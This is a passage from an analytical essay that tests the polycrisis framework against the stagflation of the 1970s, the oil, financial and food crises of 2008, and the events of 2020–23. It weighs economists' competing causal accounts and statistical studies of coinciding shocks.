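The last of these links is the best example of interaction in the period. The loan contracts specified how a rise in interest rates would be passed on to the borrower, so there is no need to infer the connection from the timing of events.

The claim that the oil shock came first is harder to defend. Food prices had nearly doubled before the embargo, so the oil shock cannot have started that rise, although high fuel and fertiliser prices may have kept food expensive in 1974. Americans were also short of petrol before the war. Hamilton quotes a newspaper report from June 1973 that more than 1,000 filling stations had closed for lack of petrol.

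### Money as the driver

Barsky and Kilian attribute both the inflation and the rise in commodity prices mainly to an expansion of the money supply. The need to defend the dollar's link to gold had restrained the Federal Reserve until 1971. To stop their currencies from rising against the dollar, foreign central banks bought dollars with newly created money, which spread the expansion abroad. Money growth in ten industrial countries jumped in 1971–72 and again in 1977–78, shortly before each bout of stagflation.

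They built a small model to show that money alone could produce stagflation. In it, the Federal Reserve permanently raises money growth by 4 percentage points a year at the start of 1971. "Awake" firms notice and set their prices according to demand, while "sleepy" firms assume that last quarter's inflation will continue. The share of sleepy firms after t quarters is e^(−0.08t), so about 53% are still sleepy after two years. Because most prices lag behind, the extra money raises output at first. Output peaks after about two years and inflation after about three, so for about a year output falls while inflation is still rising.

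For the recession of 1973–75, the model gives inflation of 10.4% a year and a fall in output of 3.0% a year, compared with actual figures of 9.6% and 1.8%. This is close for such a simple model, but Barsky and Kilian chose how quickly firms react in the model to fit the timing of that cycle. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Alan Blinder noted that the model also predicts a trough in output in early 1987, which he had never noticed in the economy.

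Barsky and Kilian's evidence from other commodities is stronger. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, and the prices of lumber and wood pulp almost doubled between 1971 and 1974. Nothing appears to have disrupted the supply of these goods. Barsky and Kilian left food out of the comparison because bad harvests had disrupted its supply. An oil embargo could hardly have raised the price of scrap metal in the year before it began, but a worldwide boom in demand would have.

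If demand was rising everywhere, oil should also have become more expensive in 1972. Barsky and Kilian attribute the delay to long-term contracts under which OPEC members sold oil to the oil companies at fixed prices. Buyers wanted more and more oil at these prices, and OPEC's output rose from 29.9 million barrels a day in January 1973 to 32.7 million in September. Producers then abandoned the contracts, raised the price to what buyers would pay and sold less. In their account, the higher price and lower output were a delayed response to demand, although a cut in supply would have produced the same pattern.

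The American economy was already weakening before the October 1973 war. The Federal Reserve had started to tighten monetary policy in early 1973, and the main index of leading economic indicators peaked that January. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence in 1973–74 came before the oil shock.

The case is much weaker for the second shock. Barsky and Kilian concede that, judging by other commodity prices, monetary conditions explain at most a third of the oil price rise of 1979–80. They doubt that lost production explains the rest, because the steepest increases began in May 1979, when world oil output was already higher than before the Iranian strikes. Another explanation is that buyers stocked up because they feared shortages, but Barsky and Kilian think this could have raised prices that much only in a booming economy.

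### The case for keeping oil as a cause

Olivier Blanchard, who also published a comment on the paper, agreed that money played a major part in the early 1970s and that a slowdown was coming anyway. He objected that Barsky and Kilian defined stagflation as high inflation with low growth, when they should have explained rising inflation with high unemployment. From 1973 to 1975, American unemployment averaged 6.4%, well above what economists had thought normal, and inflation rose by about 5 percentage points.

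His argument uses the Phillips curve, a standard relation between unemployment and inflation:

π − πᵉ = −a(u − u*)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, u is unemployment, u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations, and a is a positive number. If unemployment is above u*, inflation must be lower than people expected. But inflation was rising, so people must have expected it to rise even faster. Sleepy firms would make the opposite mistake, expecting less inflation than occurred. The puzzle goes away if something raised u*, and a jump in the price of oil is an obvious candidate. Barsky replied that expected inflation might exceed actual inflation in their model if the awake firms responded strongly enough, but this is only a possibility.

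Barsky and Kilian also argued against the oil explanation using the GDP deflator. Imported oil enters consumer prices directly but is not part of the deflator, and only two of the five big oil price changes since 1970 led to large changes in deflator inflation. Blanchard answered that oil can affect the deflator through wages. If energy makes up 5% of what people buy, a 50% rise in its relative price could add about 5 percentage points to inflation once workers demand compensation. His calculation assumes that the central bank supplies all the money that the higher prices require, so even in his account the inflation depends partly on monetary policy.

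Hamilton argues that politics played a role. He accepts that the price of oil would have risen anyway, because American fields were declining and the dollar was losing value. But if the motive for the embargo was economic, he argues, Arab and non-Arab producers should have behaved alike. Instead, Iran increased its output while the Arab states cut theirs. The most militant Arab governments led the embargo, including some with no oil to sell. Barsky and Kilian reply that producers were already discussing an embargo in July 1973, and that they lifted the embargo once the price was high enough, even though it had not achieved its political aims.

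The two sides only partly disagree. Barsky and Kilian do not deny that politics affected the timing, and Hamilton does not deny that the market was ready for a large price increase. Blinder thought causation ran in both directions, and that government spending before Nixon's re-election in 1972 mattered as well as money growth. He added that it would be a mistake to argue that money growth caused the 1973 war or the fall of the Shah of Iran.

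The most reasonable view seems to be that loose money was probably a common cause of the inflation and of much of the first oil price rise, but did not cause the bad harvests or the Iranian revolution. Loose money may also have acted partly through oil. Blanchard observed that monetary expansion could have produced stagflation if it raised the price of oil, and higher oil prices then raised both unemployment and inflation. In that case the crises would have had a common driver, and one would also have made another worse.

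The polycrisis framework can accommodate any of these accounts. An analyst could draw a diagram with loose money as a common stress, the embargo as a trigger, and arrows from energy to the wider economy. But the diagram would look much the same whether preventing the embargo would have averted the recession or hardly affected it, so it would not answer the question that mattered to governments.

### Why timing cannot settle it

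A shared driver can easily affect one system sooner than another, so the rise in oil prices in the 1970s did not necessarily cause the economic contraction that followed. Lumber traded freely and its price responded to demand within months, whereas oil was sold under contract and its price responded late. The order in which prices moved therefore reflects how quickly each market could adjust, and may be weak evidence of which affected which.

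The gaps between oil shocks and recessions also vary widely. Barsky and Kilian (2004) note that the recession of November 1973 came immediately after the war and the embargo, but the one of March 2001 came two years after the OPEC meeting that had raised prices. If any delay from a few weeks to two years counts, most recessions will have an oil shock before them.

Hamilton (1983) tested the hypothesis that "some third set of influences" had caused both the oil price increases and the American recessions before 1973. He examined the history of each episode and ran statistical tests, and found that earlier movements in other economic variables did not predict the oil price changes. This is evidence against a common cause, but only against one that would have shown up in the variables he used.

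Disruptions that the suspected driver could not have caused would provide better evidence. Kilian (2010) applies this approach to oil by studying how production shortfalls due to wars and other outside political events affect growth and inflation. It is difficult to estimate what production would have been without these events. Kilian has argued that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were pumping unusually large amounts in September 1973 and would have cut back somewhat even without an embargo. If so, the usual estimate of the shortfall, 4.4 million barrels a day, is too high.

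Another approach is to separate the causes of a rise in oil prices. Kilian (2009) points out that a worldwide surge in demand affects the American economy directly, by increasing orders for its goods, and indirectly, by making oil more expensive. Asking what the higher oil price would do with everything else held constant makes no sense, because the surge changes other things too. He therefore uses a statistical model of the world oil market to estimate the effects of supply and demand shocks separately.

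In the 1980s, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iran and Iraq attacked tankers in the Gulf, without any lasting rise in oil prices. Demand was weak, which supports the view that political shocks need a tight market to do much damage. In the 2000s, oil became much more expensive without bringing back stagflation. *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* describes one explanation, that the public trusted central banks to keep prices stable and growth in emerging Asia was driving up demand for oil. But the same facts might also fit the theory that stagflation comes from how central banks respond to oil shocks, and that by the 2000s they had learned to respond better.

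### Symptoms and drivers

Nixon's price controls are the clearest example of treating a symptom. They held down measured inflation in 1973, but it jumped when the government lifted them in April 1974. For oil, they encouraged consumption and discouraged domestic production, which made the shortages worse. Hamilton cites an estimate that the time spent queuing added 50% to the cost of petrol for city dwellers in March 1974. Controls on crude oil nevertheless remained in some form until January 1981.

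In 1974, industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks of oil and to share oil in a severe shortage. If oil caused the decade's troubles, these measures addressed the cause, but in Barsky and Kilian's account they addressed only one symptom. The agency did not activate its sharing scheme in 1979 and couldn't stop that year's panic buying. The stocks were more useful in 1991, when members released some of them during the Gulf War. Holding stocks was a sensible precaution under either theory, because it restored some of the spare capacity that the United States had lost.

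Monetary tightening acted on loose money, the driver that Barsky and Kilian propose. Inflation fell from 9.1% a year in 1980–81 to an average of 3.3% after 1982, although American unemployment reached 10.8%. This does not prove that loose money had caused the inflation, since a central bank can usually bring down inflation from any source if it accepts a deep enough recession. The high interest rates that lowered inflation also helped push Latin America into its debt crisis.

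Much of the relief from expensive oil came without a coordinated plan. High prices led consumers to use less and brought new producers such as Britain, Norway and Angola into the market. OPEC's share of world output fell from two-thirds in 1977 to less than half in 1982. Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production to support the price, then gave up, and oil fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to $12 in 1986. A map of the crisis drawn in 1980 with only reinforcing loops would have left out the ways high prices reduced demand and increased supply.

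## 2008 and 2009: banks, oil and grain

In 2008 oil and grain prices rose sharply, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and every major region's economy began to contract. Homer-Dixon and colleagues use these events to illustrate synchronous failure, dividing them into a financial-energy crisis and a food-energy crisis, which they see as connected by oil. Economists who have studied them mostly agree that oil mattered, but disagree about how much and about whether its price was a cause or a symptom of the crises.

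### The financial-energy crisis

World demand for liquid fuels had grown by 1–2% a year since the mid-1990s, led by China and India. A growing share of conventional oil came from ageing fields whose output fell every year, and new oil took more and more energy to find and extract. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think these three stresses used up the oil market's slack. Oil cost $90 a barrel in January 2008, nearly $150 by the middle of the year and less than $50 at the end.

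A small shortage could move the price that far because drivers hardly cut back when petrol prices rose. *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* (Hamilton, 2009) cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of petrol reduced American consumption by only 0.03–0.08% in the short run in 2001–06, compared with 0.21–0.34% in the late 1970s. If the figure is 0.05%, the price has to rise by about 20% for drivers to use 1% less petrol.

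In finance, the slow stresses were easy credit and light regulation, which dated from the 1980s. Banks bundled loans into securities and sold them on, so the eventual owner of a mortgage often knew little about the borrower. Rating agencies gave top grades to very poor assets. Many of the connections in the system came to run through a few huge institutions, and banks' balance sheets grew more alike.

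The two systems had influenced each other for years. Credit-driven growth raised oil consumption, and cheap oil from 1986 to the early 2000s lowered transport costs and helped firms build global supply chains. Homer-Dixon and colleagues propose that these influences brought both systems to a critical point by mid-2008.

They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the financial crisis, but they propose the price of petrol in the United States, which passed $4 a gallon in early June 2008. Many people in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida had precarious finances and commutes of two hours or more. In this account, expensive petrol made their houses unaffordable, defaults soared, and securities backed by the mortgages lost their value. After Lehman failed in September, banks and firms could no longer tell which of their partners were solvent, so they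 stopped dealing with one another and world trade collapsed.

### The food-energy crisis

The average world food price nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues identify four slow stresses: good new farmland was running out, extra fertiliser and machinery brought smaller gains, climate change was making extreme weather more common, and a growing, richer population was eating more, especially meat. Grain stocks left over from 2007 were low, so shocks such as a long Australian drought had an unusually large effect on prices.

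High oil prices affected the food system by raising the cost of running machinery and making fertiliser, and by encouraging farmers to grow crops for biofuel. High food prices reportedly hurt tens of millions of people and caused a temporary surge in malnutrition, when about a billion people were already malnourished. Riots and violence broke out in dozens of poor countries, including Bangladesh, Cameroon, Egypt and Yemen.

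### Was energy the synchroniser?

Homer-Dixon and colleagues hypothesise that energy synchronises other systems. They cite as support that both crises came in the same year and that oil was central to each. They think trade, transport and the internet may also synchronise systems, but only by drawing on energy themselves.

Prices of other commodities cast some doubt on this. In a comment published with Hamilton's paper, Kilian calculated that between June 2001 and June 2008 prices rose, after inflation, by 332% for oil, 235% for metals and 67% for industrial raw materials. Expensive energy makes metal more expensive to produce, but probably not by that much. A worldwide boom in demand, mainly from unexpectedly fast growth in Asia, explains all three increases more easily.

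Oil also had its own supply problem. World production stopped growing after 2005, and both Hamilton and Kilian think this is why the price rose so steeply. But the boom came first, and Kilian offers three possible reasons for it: Asia's economies may have been transforming independently, the US Federal Reserve may have kept interest rates too low, or regulators may have failed to restrain American finance and housing. If either of the last two is right, the same mistakes inflated both the housing bubble and the price of oil.

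In Homer-Dixon and colleagues' own account, two decades of easy credit produced the property bubble and also raised demand for oil, which makes credit a common cause of the two crises. Energy may have spread some of the damage between systems, but credit is at least as plausible an explanation for why the crises coincided.

### How much of the recession came from oil

Vehicle sales are good evidence that expensive oil hurt the American economy. A general fall in income would reduce sales of every kind of vehicle, whereas expensive petrol should mainly reduce sales of the vehicles that use the most fuel. Hamilton reports that in May, June and July 2008 sales of American-made sport utility vehicles were more than 25% lower than a year earlier. Sales of American-made cars fell by only 7%, and sales of imported cars rose by 10%.

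Hamilton then estimated how the economy would have grown if vehicle output had not fallen, and how it would have grown without the oil shock. For the oil shock he used two earlier models, one by Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí and one of his own. The estimates use the output figures available in early 2009.

| Scenario | Growth, late 2007 to September 2008 (% a year) | Growth, late 2007 to December 2008 (% a year) |
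|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| No fall in vehicle output | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| No oil shock (Blanchard and Galí's model) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| No oil shock (Hamilton's 2003 model) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Hamilton concludes that without the oil shock the economy would have grown slowly up to September 2008, and nobody would have called it a recession. That seems reasonable. When the last three months of the year are included, however, only his 2003 model shows no slump without the oil shock, and he finds it hard to believe that oil could account for the whole downturn when housing was doing so badly. Blinder, who also commented on the paper, agrees about the earlier months but points out that output fell at an annual rate of 6.3% in the last quarter. He suggests dating the recession from 15 September, the day Lehman failed.

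A statistical analysis quoted in Resilience's *Disentangling the channels of the 2007-2009 recession* (2012) gives the same order of events, with oil shocks first and financial shocks in the autumn. The size of oil's contribution is much less certain. *The Role of Oil Price Shocks in Causing U.S. Recessions* (Kilian and Vigfusson, 2016) compares two models. In the simpler one, oil explains a fall of at most 1% in American output after mid-2007. In the other, which gives special weight to oil price rises above the previous three-year high, oil explains a fall of up to 5%. Statistical tests could not show which model was right.

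Hamilton's account provides an independent measure of stress, which the theory of overload usually lacks. American consumers responded little when the price of oil rose by 59% between July 2004 and August 2005, but strongly when it rose by 86% between August 2007 and June 2008. Energy's share of consumer spending had risen from just over 4% in 2002 to almost twice that in 2008, and Hamilton thinks that people ignored the earlier price increases because they could afford to.

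The proposed link from petrol to mortgages is weaker. Homer-Dixon and colleagues rely on Hamilton's account of research by Joe Cortright on five American metropolitan areas. In 2007, house prices there were likely to rise slightly near the centre and fall in districts with long commutes, and foreclosures were more common farther out. But this price pattern appeared before petrol reached $4 a gallon, and housing had already taken nearly a percentage point off economic growth in the year to September 2007. If people in the outer suburbs were already worse credit risks, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues say, they might have defaulted first whatever the price of petrol. Expensive petrol probably pushed some households into default in 2008, but it can't have started the housing crisis.

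Falling incomes may also have caused defaults. Hamilton thinks the mild recession eventually raised defaults enough to threaten the banks, but he calls it a matter of conjecture whether the banking crisis would otherwise have been avoided or just postponed.

The link from finance back to oil is much firmer. As the financial crisis shrank the world economy, the price of oil fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, which ended the oil price shock. The fall hurt oil exporters but helped everyone who had to buy fuel.

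### Export bans, biofuels and weather

Homer-Dixon and colleagues mention that Brazil, India and Vietnam banned some food exports, which drove prices higher. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, tried to measure the effect of such policies. When world prices jump, exporting countries restrict exports to keep food cheap at home, and importing countries cut tariffs for the same reason. Because these policies hold down domestic prices, consumers have less reason to eat less and farmers have less reason to grow more, so the world price has to rise further before supply matches demand. If every government lets only half of any change in the world price reach its domestic market, a shortage raises the world price twice as much as it otherwise would.

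The world price of rice rose by 127% between 2005 and 2008. Martin and Anderson estimate that trade policies alone would have raised it by about 46%. Since 1.46 × 1.55 is roughly 2.27, bad harvests and other shocks alone would have raised it by about 55%. Trade policy's share of the rise is therefore 46/(46 + 55), or about 45%. The same calculation for wheat, whose price rose by 114%, gives about 30%.

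The two separate effects on rice add up to 101%, so 26 points of the increase came from their combination. This is interaction in the sense defined earlier, though in prices rather than harm, and it follows from the assumption that the effects multiply. The estimates are also rough because Martin and Anderson assume that harvests could not respond in the short run and that consumers in all countries react equally to prices, and because their data for developing countries in these years are poor.

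Even so, the main point is probably right. Each government that protected its own consumers made it harder for others to protect theirs, which fits poorly with the idea of coping capacity. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better and anyone who stays seated sees worse. Governments had behaved much the same way in 1972–74, so this part of the crisis did not depend on the recent growth in global connections.

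It is harder to divide the rest of the price rise between oil, biofuels and weather. Martin and Anderson's method treats all three as outside shocks, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not estimate each one's share. Dearer oil raised farmers' fuel and fertiliser costs, but that does not tell us how much of the price rise it caused. The biofuel link was partly a political choice. An American law of 2005 required fuel producers to blend in a set amount of biofuel, so some cropland would have gone to fuel even if oil had stayed cheap. Rice, though hardly used for biofuel, rose in price more than wheat did.

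### Food prices and unrest

The evidence that food prices caused the riots of 2008 is mainly timing, which is weak evidence because world food prices rose for every country at once. Fuel prices, which can also cause unrest, rose at the same time. Testing the claim would require comparing countries that had riots with countries that faced similar prices but did not.

World prices are also a poor measure of what people paid. If governments let about half of the change in world prices reach local markets, as Martin and Anderson think is typical for rice and wheat, local prices rose much less than world prices, and by different amounts in different places. Blinder notes that US consumer food prices rose by only 5% in 2007 and 6% in 2008. A convincing test would compare local prices with local unrest month by month, and allow for the possibility that unrest disrupts food supplies.

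Homer-Dixon and colleagues extend the argument to the Arab uprisings. Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after drought and record heat, and by the last quarter of the year world food prices had passed their 2008 level. They think this price rise was likely a "proximate trigger" of the uprisings that began in Tunisia that December and spread to nearly ten countries. But the later guide by Lawrence and colleagues, including Homer-Dixon, identifies the trigger as a fruit vendor's self-immolation. Food prices that had been high for months look more like a stress. They plausibly made people poorer and angrier, but the evidence does not show that they were necessary for the uprisings.

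### The rescue of the banks

Homer-Dixon and colleagues credit the largest coordinated central-bank intervention in history with halting the financial crisis in late 2008 and early 2009. Central banks supplied trillions of dollars to institutions that could not borrow elsewhere, and governments took over hundreds of failing banks and companies. Nobody can observe what would have happened without these measures. American output still fell at an annual rate of 5.7% in the first quarter of 2009, but the banking system kept working, so coping capacity held in at least that sense.

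The financial system held because central banks can create money. An analyst who had measured only the banks' reserves in August 2008 would have badly underestimated the system's capacity, which grew during the crisis as governments decided how far they would go. The rescue also qualifies the worry that a tightly connected world has no unaffected places left to send help, because in this case the help came from institutions inside the stricken system.

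Nobody can create grain in the same way. Many countries had run down their grain reserves because they trusted world markets to supply them, and the World Food Programme had limited resources. The food system recovered more slowly, as high prices led farmers in the main wheat and maize exporting countries to produce 25–30% more the following year. By then, many poor families had already gone hungry.

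Efforts to save the banks may have made food and oil more expensive. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly in early 2008, and some economists argued that this encouraged investors to buy commodities. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, attributed the price rises mainly to demand from emerging economies and limited supply. If his critics were right, the rate cuts that helped the financial system cope also reduced the coping capacity of the food and energy systems.

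### What two chosen cases can show

Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their two cases "illustrations", and Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* reports that one co-author, Oonsie Biggs, sees the framework as an initial guide for systematic analysis. The cases show that the framework can organise the events of a complicated year, but they cannot show how often the same stresses build up without a synchronous failure, because Homer-Dixon and colleagues picked a year in which one seemed to have happened.

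Research on oil and recessions shows how much it can matter which cases are counted. On his blog Econbrowser, Hamilton counted an oil price rise around 10 of 11 American recessions since the Second World War, though he has never claimed that oil was the sole cause. Kilian and Vigfusson instead asked how often a recession followed a large rise in oil prices, and found that this happened after only five of the eight such rises since 1974. Their model with the larger role for oil fitted the data 22% better than the simple model when they looked only at recessions, but 59% worse when they included all the major price rises.

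Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that researchers list the crises of the past century and look for trends. Such a list would have the same weakness unless it also included periods of high stress without a crisis. It could start with the years just after their two cases. By spring 2011 food prices were 20% above their 2008 level, and the oil price rise of 2011–12 was about as large as that of 1981, yet the United States had no recession. Europe had a debt crisis, but it began before that rise in oil prices. We would expect this if fragile banks, more than expensive oil, had made 2008 so much worse than an ordinary commodity boom.

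## 2020 to 2023: pandemic, war and the dispute over the word

Between 2020 and 2023 the world went through a pandemic, a shortage of goods, the fastest inflation in rich countries in about forty years and the largest war in Europe since 1945. These events made "polycrisis" a common word and gave its critics many examples to use against it. Some of the links between the events are easy to trace, but others are inferred mainly from the order in which things happened, which turned out to be weak evidence in the case of the 1970s.

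### From Covid-19 to expensive food

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, governments closed factories, shops and borders. People who could not travel or eat out bought goods instead, and many governments gave them enough money to keep buying. Demand for goods recovered before supply did, so by 2021 firms were short of shipping space and computer chips, and prices were climbing. Mackenzie and Sahay recall that people in wealthy countries could still mistake the autumn of 2021 for a relatively calm moment, because vaccines had made the pandemic less acute and central banks had not yet raised interest rates in response to inflation.

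Lawrence and colleagues attribute much of the inflation to heavy government spending in response to the pandemic. In their terms, a crisis in the health system triggered one in the economy, but through a policy that also kept millions of people solvent. They also see a slow stress behind the pandemic itself. As the climate warms and habitats break up, people encounter unfamiliar animal species, and viruses have more chances to cross into humans. This is a plausible reason to expect more pandemics, but it isn't evidence of how this one began, which scientists still dispute.

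Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The war worsened inflation that was already under way, with American consumer prices nearly 8% higher than a year earlier. European countries had to quickly replace much of the 150 billion cubic metres of natural gas that Russia had exported by pipeline each year, according to the magazine Phenomenal World (2022). Russia and Ukraine had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and the fighting closed Ukraine's ports. Natural gas is also the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, so the energy shortage raised the cost of growing the next harvest.

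Lawrence and colleagues call the invasion a "common trigger", a single event that sets off crises in several systems already under stress. They added this to the pathways that ecologists had described. It works like a common cause, except that it is sudden. The invasion and the sanctions that followed would have disrupted the energy and food systems even if those systems had not affected each other. The fertiliser link then made the food crisis worse than the war alone would have.

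The pandemic has no obvious causal connection with Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, although people often describe these years as a single chain of events. The pandemic and the war are better understood as two largely separate disruptions whose effects combined in prices and public budgets. Lawrence and colleagues' map of the period fits this reading, with many arrows leading out of the pandemic and many leading into inflation. However, the map cannot show how much each cause contributed to inflation, and Lawrence and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows exactly how the crises connect.

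There are good reasons to think the pandemic and the war did more harm together than they would have done separately. Governments that had borrowed heavily in 2020 and 2021 had to borrow again to subsidise energy bills. Central banks would normally cut interest rates when a war slows the economy, but inflation forced them to raise rates. Tooze gives the example of Britain, where a panic in the bond market brought down the government in October 2022. The immediate cause was a package of unfunded tax cuts, but Tooze points to two reasons investors were already nervous: the huge cost of energy subsidies and the Bank of England's plan to reduce its holdings of bonds bought during the pandemic.

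Some effects went in the other direction too. Many households in rich countries had saved money during the lockdowns, and those savings helped them pay for heating in 2022.

Sri Lanka was in a debt crisis before the war began. Mackenzie and Sahay's first newsletter includes a photograph of a protest in Colombo on 15 March 2022, when the crisis had made food and fuel either unavailable or extremely expensive. The protest took place less than three weeks after the invasion, so the war could have deepened the crisis but not caused it. The pandemic had emptied the country's hotels, a major source of foreign currency. The government had also cut taxes in 2019 and abruptly banned chemical fertiliser in 2021, and an analyst who looked only for global shocks would miss both decisions.

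### One cause and one fix

Tooze's essay in the *Financial Times*, published a few days after the British government fell, contains the most widely read claim about what causes a polycrisis. He writes that in the 1970s a Eurocommunist, an ecologist and an anxious conservative could each still blame their worries on a single cause, such as late capitalism, too much or too little economic growth, or an excess of entitlement. This let them imagine a sweeping solution, such as social revolution or neoliberalism, the programme of freer markets and smaller government that spread from about 1980. He finds the crises since about 2007 disorienting because nobody can now convincingly name "a single cause and, by implication, a single fix".

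Tooze's wording is more careful than many summaries of it. He says only that people could believe the troubles of the 1970s had one cause, not that they did have one. His evidence that this belief has gone is that hardly anyone now expects "the market" to calm political arguments, deliver growth and win a cold war, as people might have in the 1980s. But the failure of one solution does not prove that the problems have many causes, because it may have been the wrong solution.

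The inference from causes to fixes is also weaker than "by implication" suggests. Crises with one cause may need several remedies once they have begun to worsen each other, or if the damage is hard to reverse, while crises with many causes may share a remedy. Grain stocks, spare hospital beds and sound public finances, for example, are useful whatever the next shock is.

Tooze thinks that if one source of tension dominated the world, it could lead to a climactic crisis and then a resolution. He instead expects a long run of improvised responses. These have worked well in the past, since people have avoided several great depressions and nuclear war and have developed vaccines, but they seldom deal with the underlying trends. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2023), he said that Juncker had been trying to describe the experience of "not a single crisis with a single clearly defined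 logic". This describes how things look to the person in charge, and a finance minister facing six emergencies might feel the same whether they had six causes or one.

### Is it just history?

According to Tooze in *Polycrisis revisited*, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the idea of a polycrisis with the words "that's just history". The columnist Andreas Kluth made a similar objection in 2023, arguing that crises have intersected before and that we don't need a new word when they do so again. One example is 1918 and 1919, when people lived through the end of a world war, an influenza pandemic that killed tens of millions, the collapse of four empires, and famine and revolution in several countries.

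Tooze had raised the question himself. His 2022 essay lists events from 2008 and 2009, including bank failures, Russia's invasion of Georgia, the breakdown of trade and climate talks, and the spread of swine flu. He answers that the scale has changed. The world has more than twice as many people as in the early 1970s, has 12,705 nuclear weapons, and emits about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. He later replied to Ferguson that "polycrisis" conveys three things that "history" does not: how unfamiliar the mixture of shocks is, the claim that they amplify each other rather than coincide by accident, and the moment when confident people stopped being sure they understood events.

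Only the claim that crises amplify each other can be tested, and it can be true even if such amplification isn't new. The crises of 1918 amplified each other too, since troop movements spread influenza. If Ferguson is right that this is normal, that is a reason to study how crises interact in every period. His point would count against the word "polycrisis" only if its users meant that the present is unique. Lawrence and colleagues accept that it isn't, because they count the 1970s and 2008 as earlier cases.

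Lawrence and colleagues argue that the present polycrisis is unprecedented in two respects. First, the world is far more connected. Air freight was six times as high in 2020 as in 1980, and container traffic was more than three times as high as in 2000. The value of world trade in goods, in current prices, rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. (American consumer prices rose about three and a half times over the same years, so the real increase was probably between three and four times.) Second, people are pushing the climate and other natural systems out of the range in which societies developed. The paper cites a projection that warming will be 50% faster between 2010 and 2040 than it was between 1970 and 2010.

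To explain how connections could make crises coincide, they use the example of several metronomes on a sliding platform. The metronomes start out of step, but each one moves the platform slightly, which nudges the others, and after a while they all tick together. Clockmakers can demonstrate this with real metronomes. To find out whether trade, finance and the internet synchronise crises in the same way, researchers need to count the crises rather than rely on figures for air freight.

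### Counting shocks that coincide

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) summarises a study by Louis Delannoy and colleagues. They combined existing records of shocks, meaning sudden events with noticeable effects, for 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They sorted the shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. Failed harvests and epidemics count as ecological, for example, and plane crashes and chemical spills as technological. Then they counted every pair of shocks that struck the same country in the same year. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a civil war in one year has three pairs.

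Coincidences between shocks became more common worldwide between 1970 and 2000. In Asia they came close to 1.75% of the theoretical maximum, in which every country suffers every type of shock every year. In other regions they peaked at between 0.5% and 1%. After 2000 they fell everywhere except the Middle East and Africa, where they levelled off. Delannoy and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common assumption in writing about polycrisis, that shocks keep growing more numerous and coinciding more often.

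Even the rise before 2000 may partly reflect the great improvement in disaster records since 1970, because more complete records show more coincidences. Suppose floods and currency crises are unrelated, and each strikes a country in 20% of years. If the records include only half of each, they will show each in 10% of years and both together in 1%. Complete records would show both together in 4% of years, a fourfold increase with no change in how often they actually coincide.

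The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of shocks. Three types of shock in one year make three pairs, but six types make fifteen. If shocks became more frequent for unrelated reasons, the number of pairs would still rise steeply.

The most common pairs in the data are not very informative either. Terrorist attacks outnumber every other type of shock by about a hundred to one, so they coincide with nearly every other type, including floods. One of the most common pairs without terrorism is a flood and a currency crisis. These probably coincide because both are common, although a bad flood could conceivably weaken a currency. The Stockholm Resilience Centre calls the clustering of shocks statistically significant and "a warning signal". However, Delannoy and colleagues do not compare the number of pairs with the number expected by chance in their main analysis, and they caution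 that two shocks in the same country and year need not be causally connected.

The study has three further drawbacks for the dispute over 2020 to 2023. Its data stop just before the pandemic. It gives a flood that killed ten people the same weight as one that killed thousands, because the records of damage were too inconsistent to use. It would also miss much of what happened in 2022, when people in countries far from Ukraine could not afford bread. Those countries had no war on their own territory and often no failed harvest, so the method would record no events to pair.

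The study therefore gives little support to the claim that crises increasingly coincide, and it cannot establish whether coinciding crises make each other worse.

Slow trends may also be a source of amplification. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023) examined what they call Anthropocene traps, after the proposed name for the age in which people dominate the planet. These are practices that start out useful but later harm people on a global scale, and by then are hard to abandon. In their worked example, hospitals and farms came to depend on antibiotics, bacteria evolved resistance, and the same happened with each new class of drug. After a staff survey, seminars and two workshops, the researchers settled on 14 traps, including short-term thinking, overconsumption, international division and reliance on autonomous technology.

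Three of the authors then judged how each trap affects each of the other 13, 182 judgements in all. They rated 83 effects as amplifying, 6 as dampening and the rest as neutral or uncertain. (They also give the number of non-neutral effects as 87 instead of 89, a minor slip.) Autonomous technology, which they track through AI and robotics, amplifies eight other traps. Short-term thinking, overconsumption and international division also amplify eight each, and no trap amplifies more.

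The ratio of 83 to 6 is so high partly because of how Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues chose the traps. They listed only trends that were harmful or likely to become so. This excluded things that relieve pressure, such as vaccines, treaties, new crops and high prices that discourage waste, so the three authors had few opportunities to record a dampening effect. They were also rating their own group's work, and other experts might have disagreed with them. The team calls the exercise a first step, which seems fair. It usefully records what some well-informed people believe about long-term trends, but it doesn't show whether sudden crises amplify each other in the same way.

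### The charge of neo-Malthusianism

The international relations scholar Daniel Drezner calls the reasoning behind the polycrisis idea neo-Malthusian. Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so hunger, disease or war must eventually cut it back. Later writers extended the argument to oil, metals and other resources. The label is damaging because many predictions of this kind have failed. In the late 1960s, for instance, some biologists expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the following decade, but farmers adopted more productive crops and harvests grew faster than the population.

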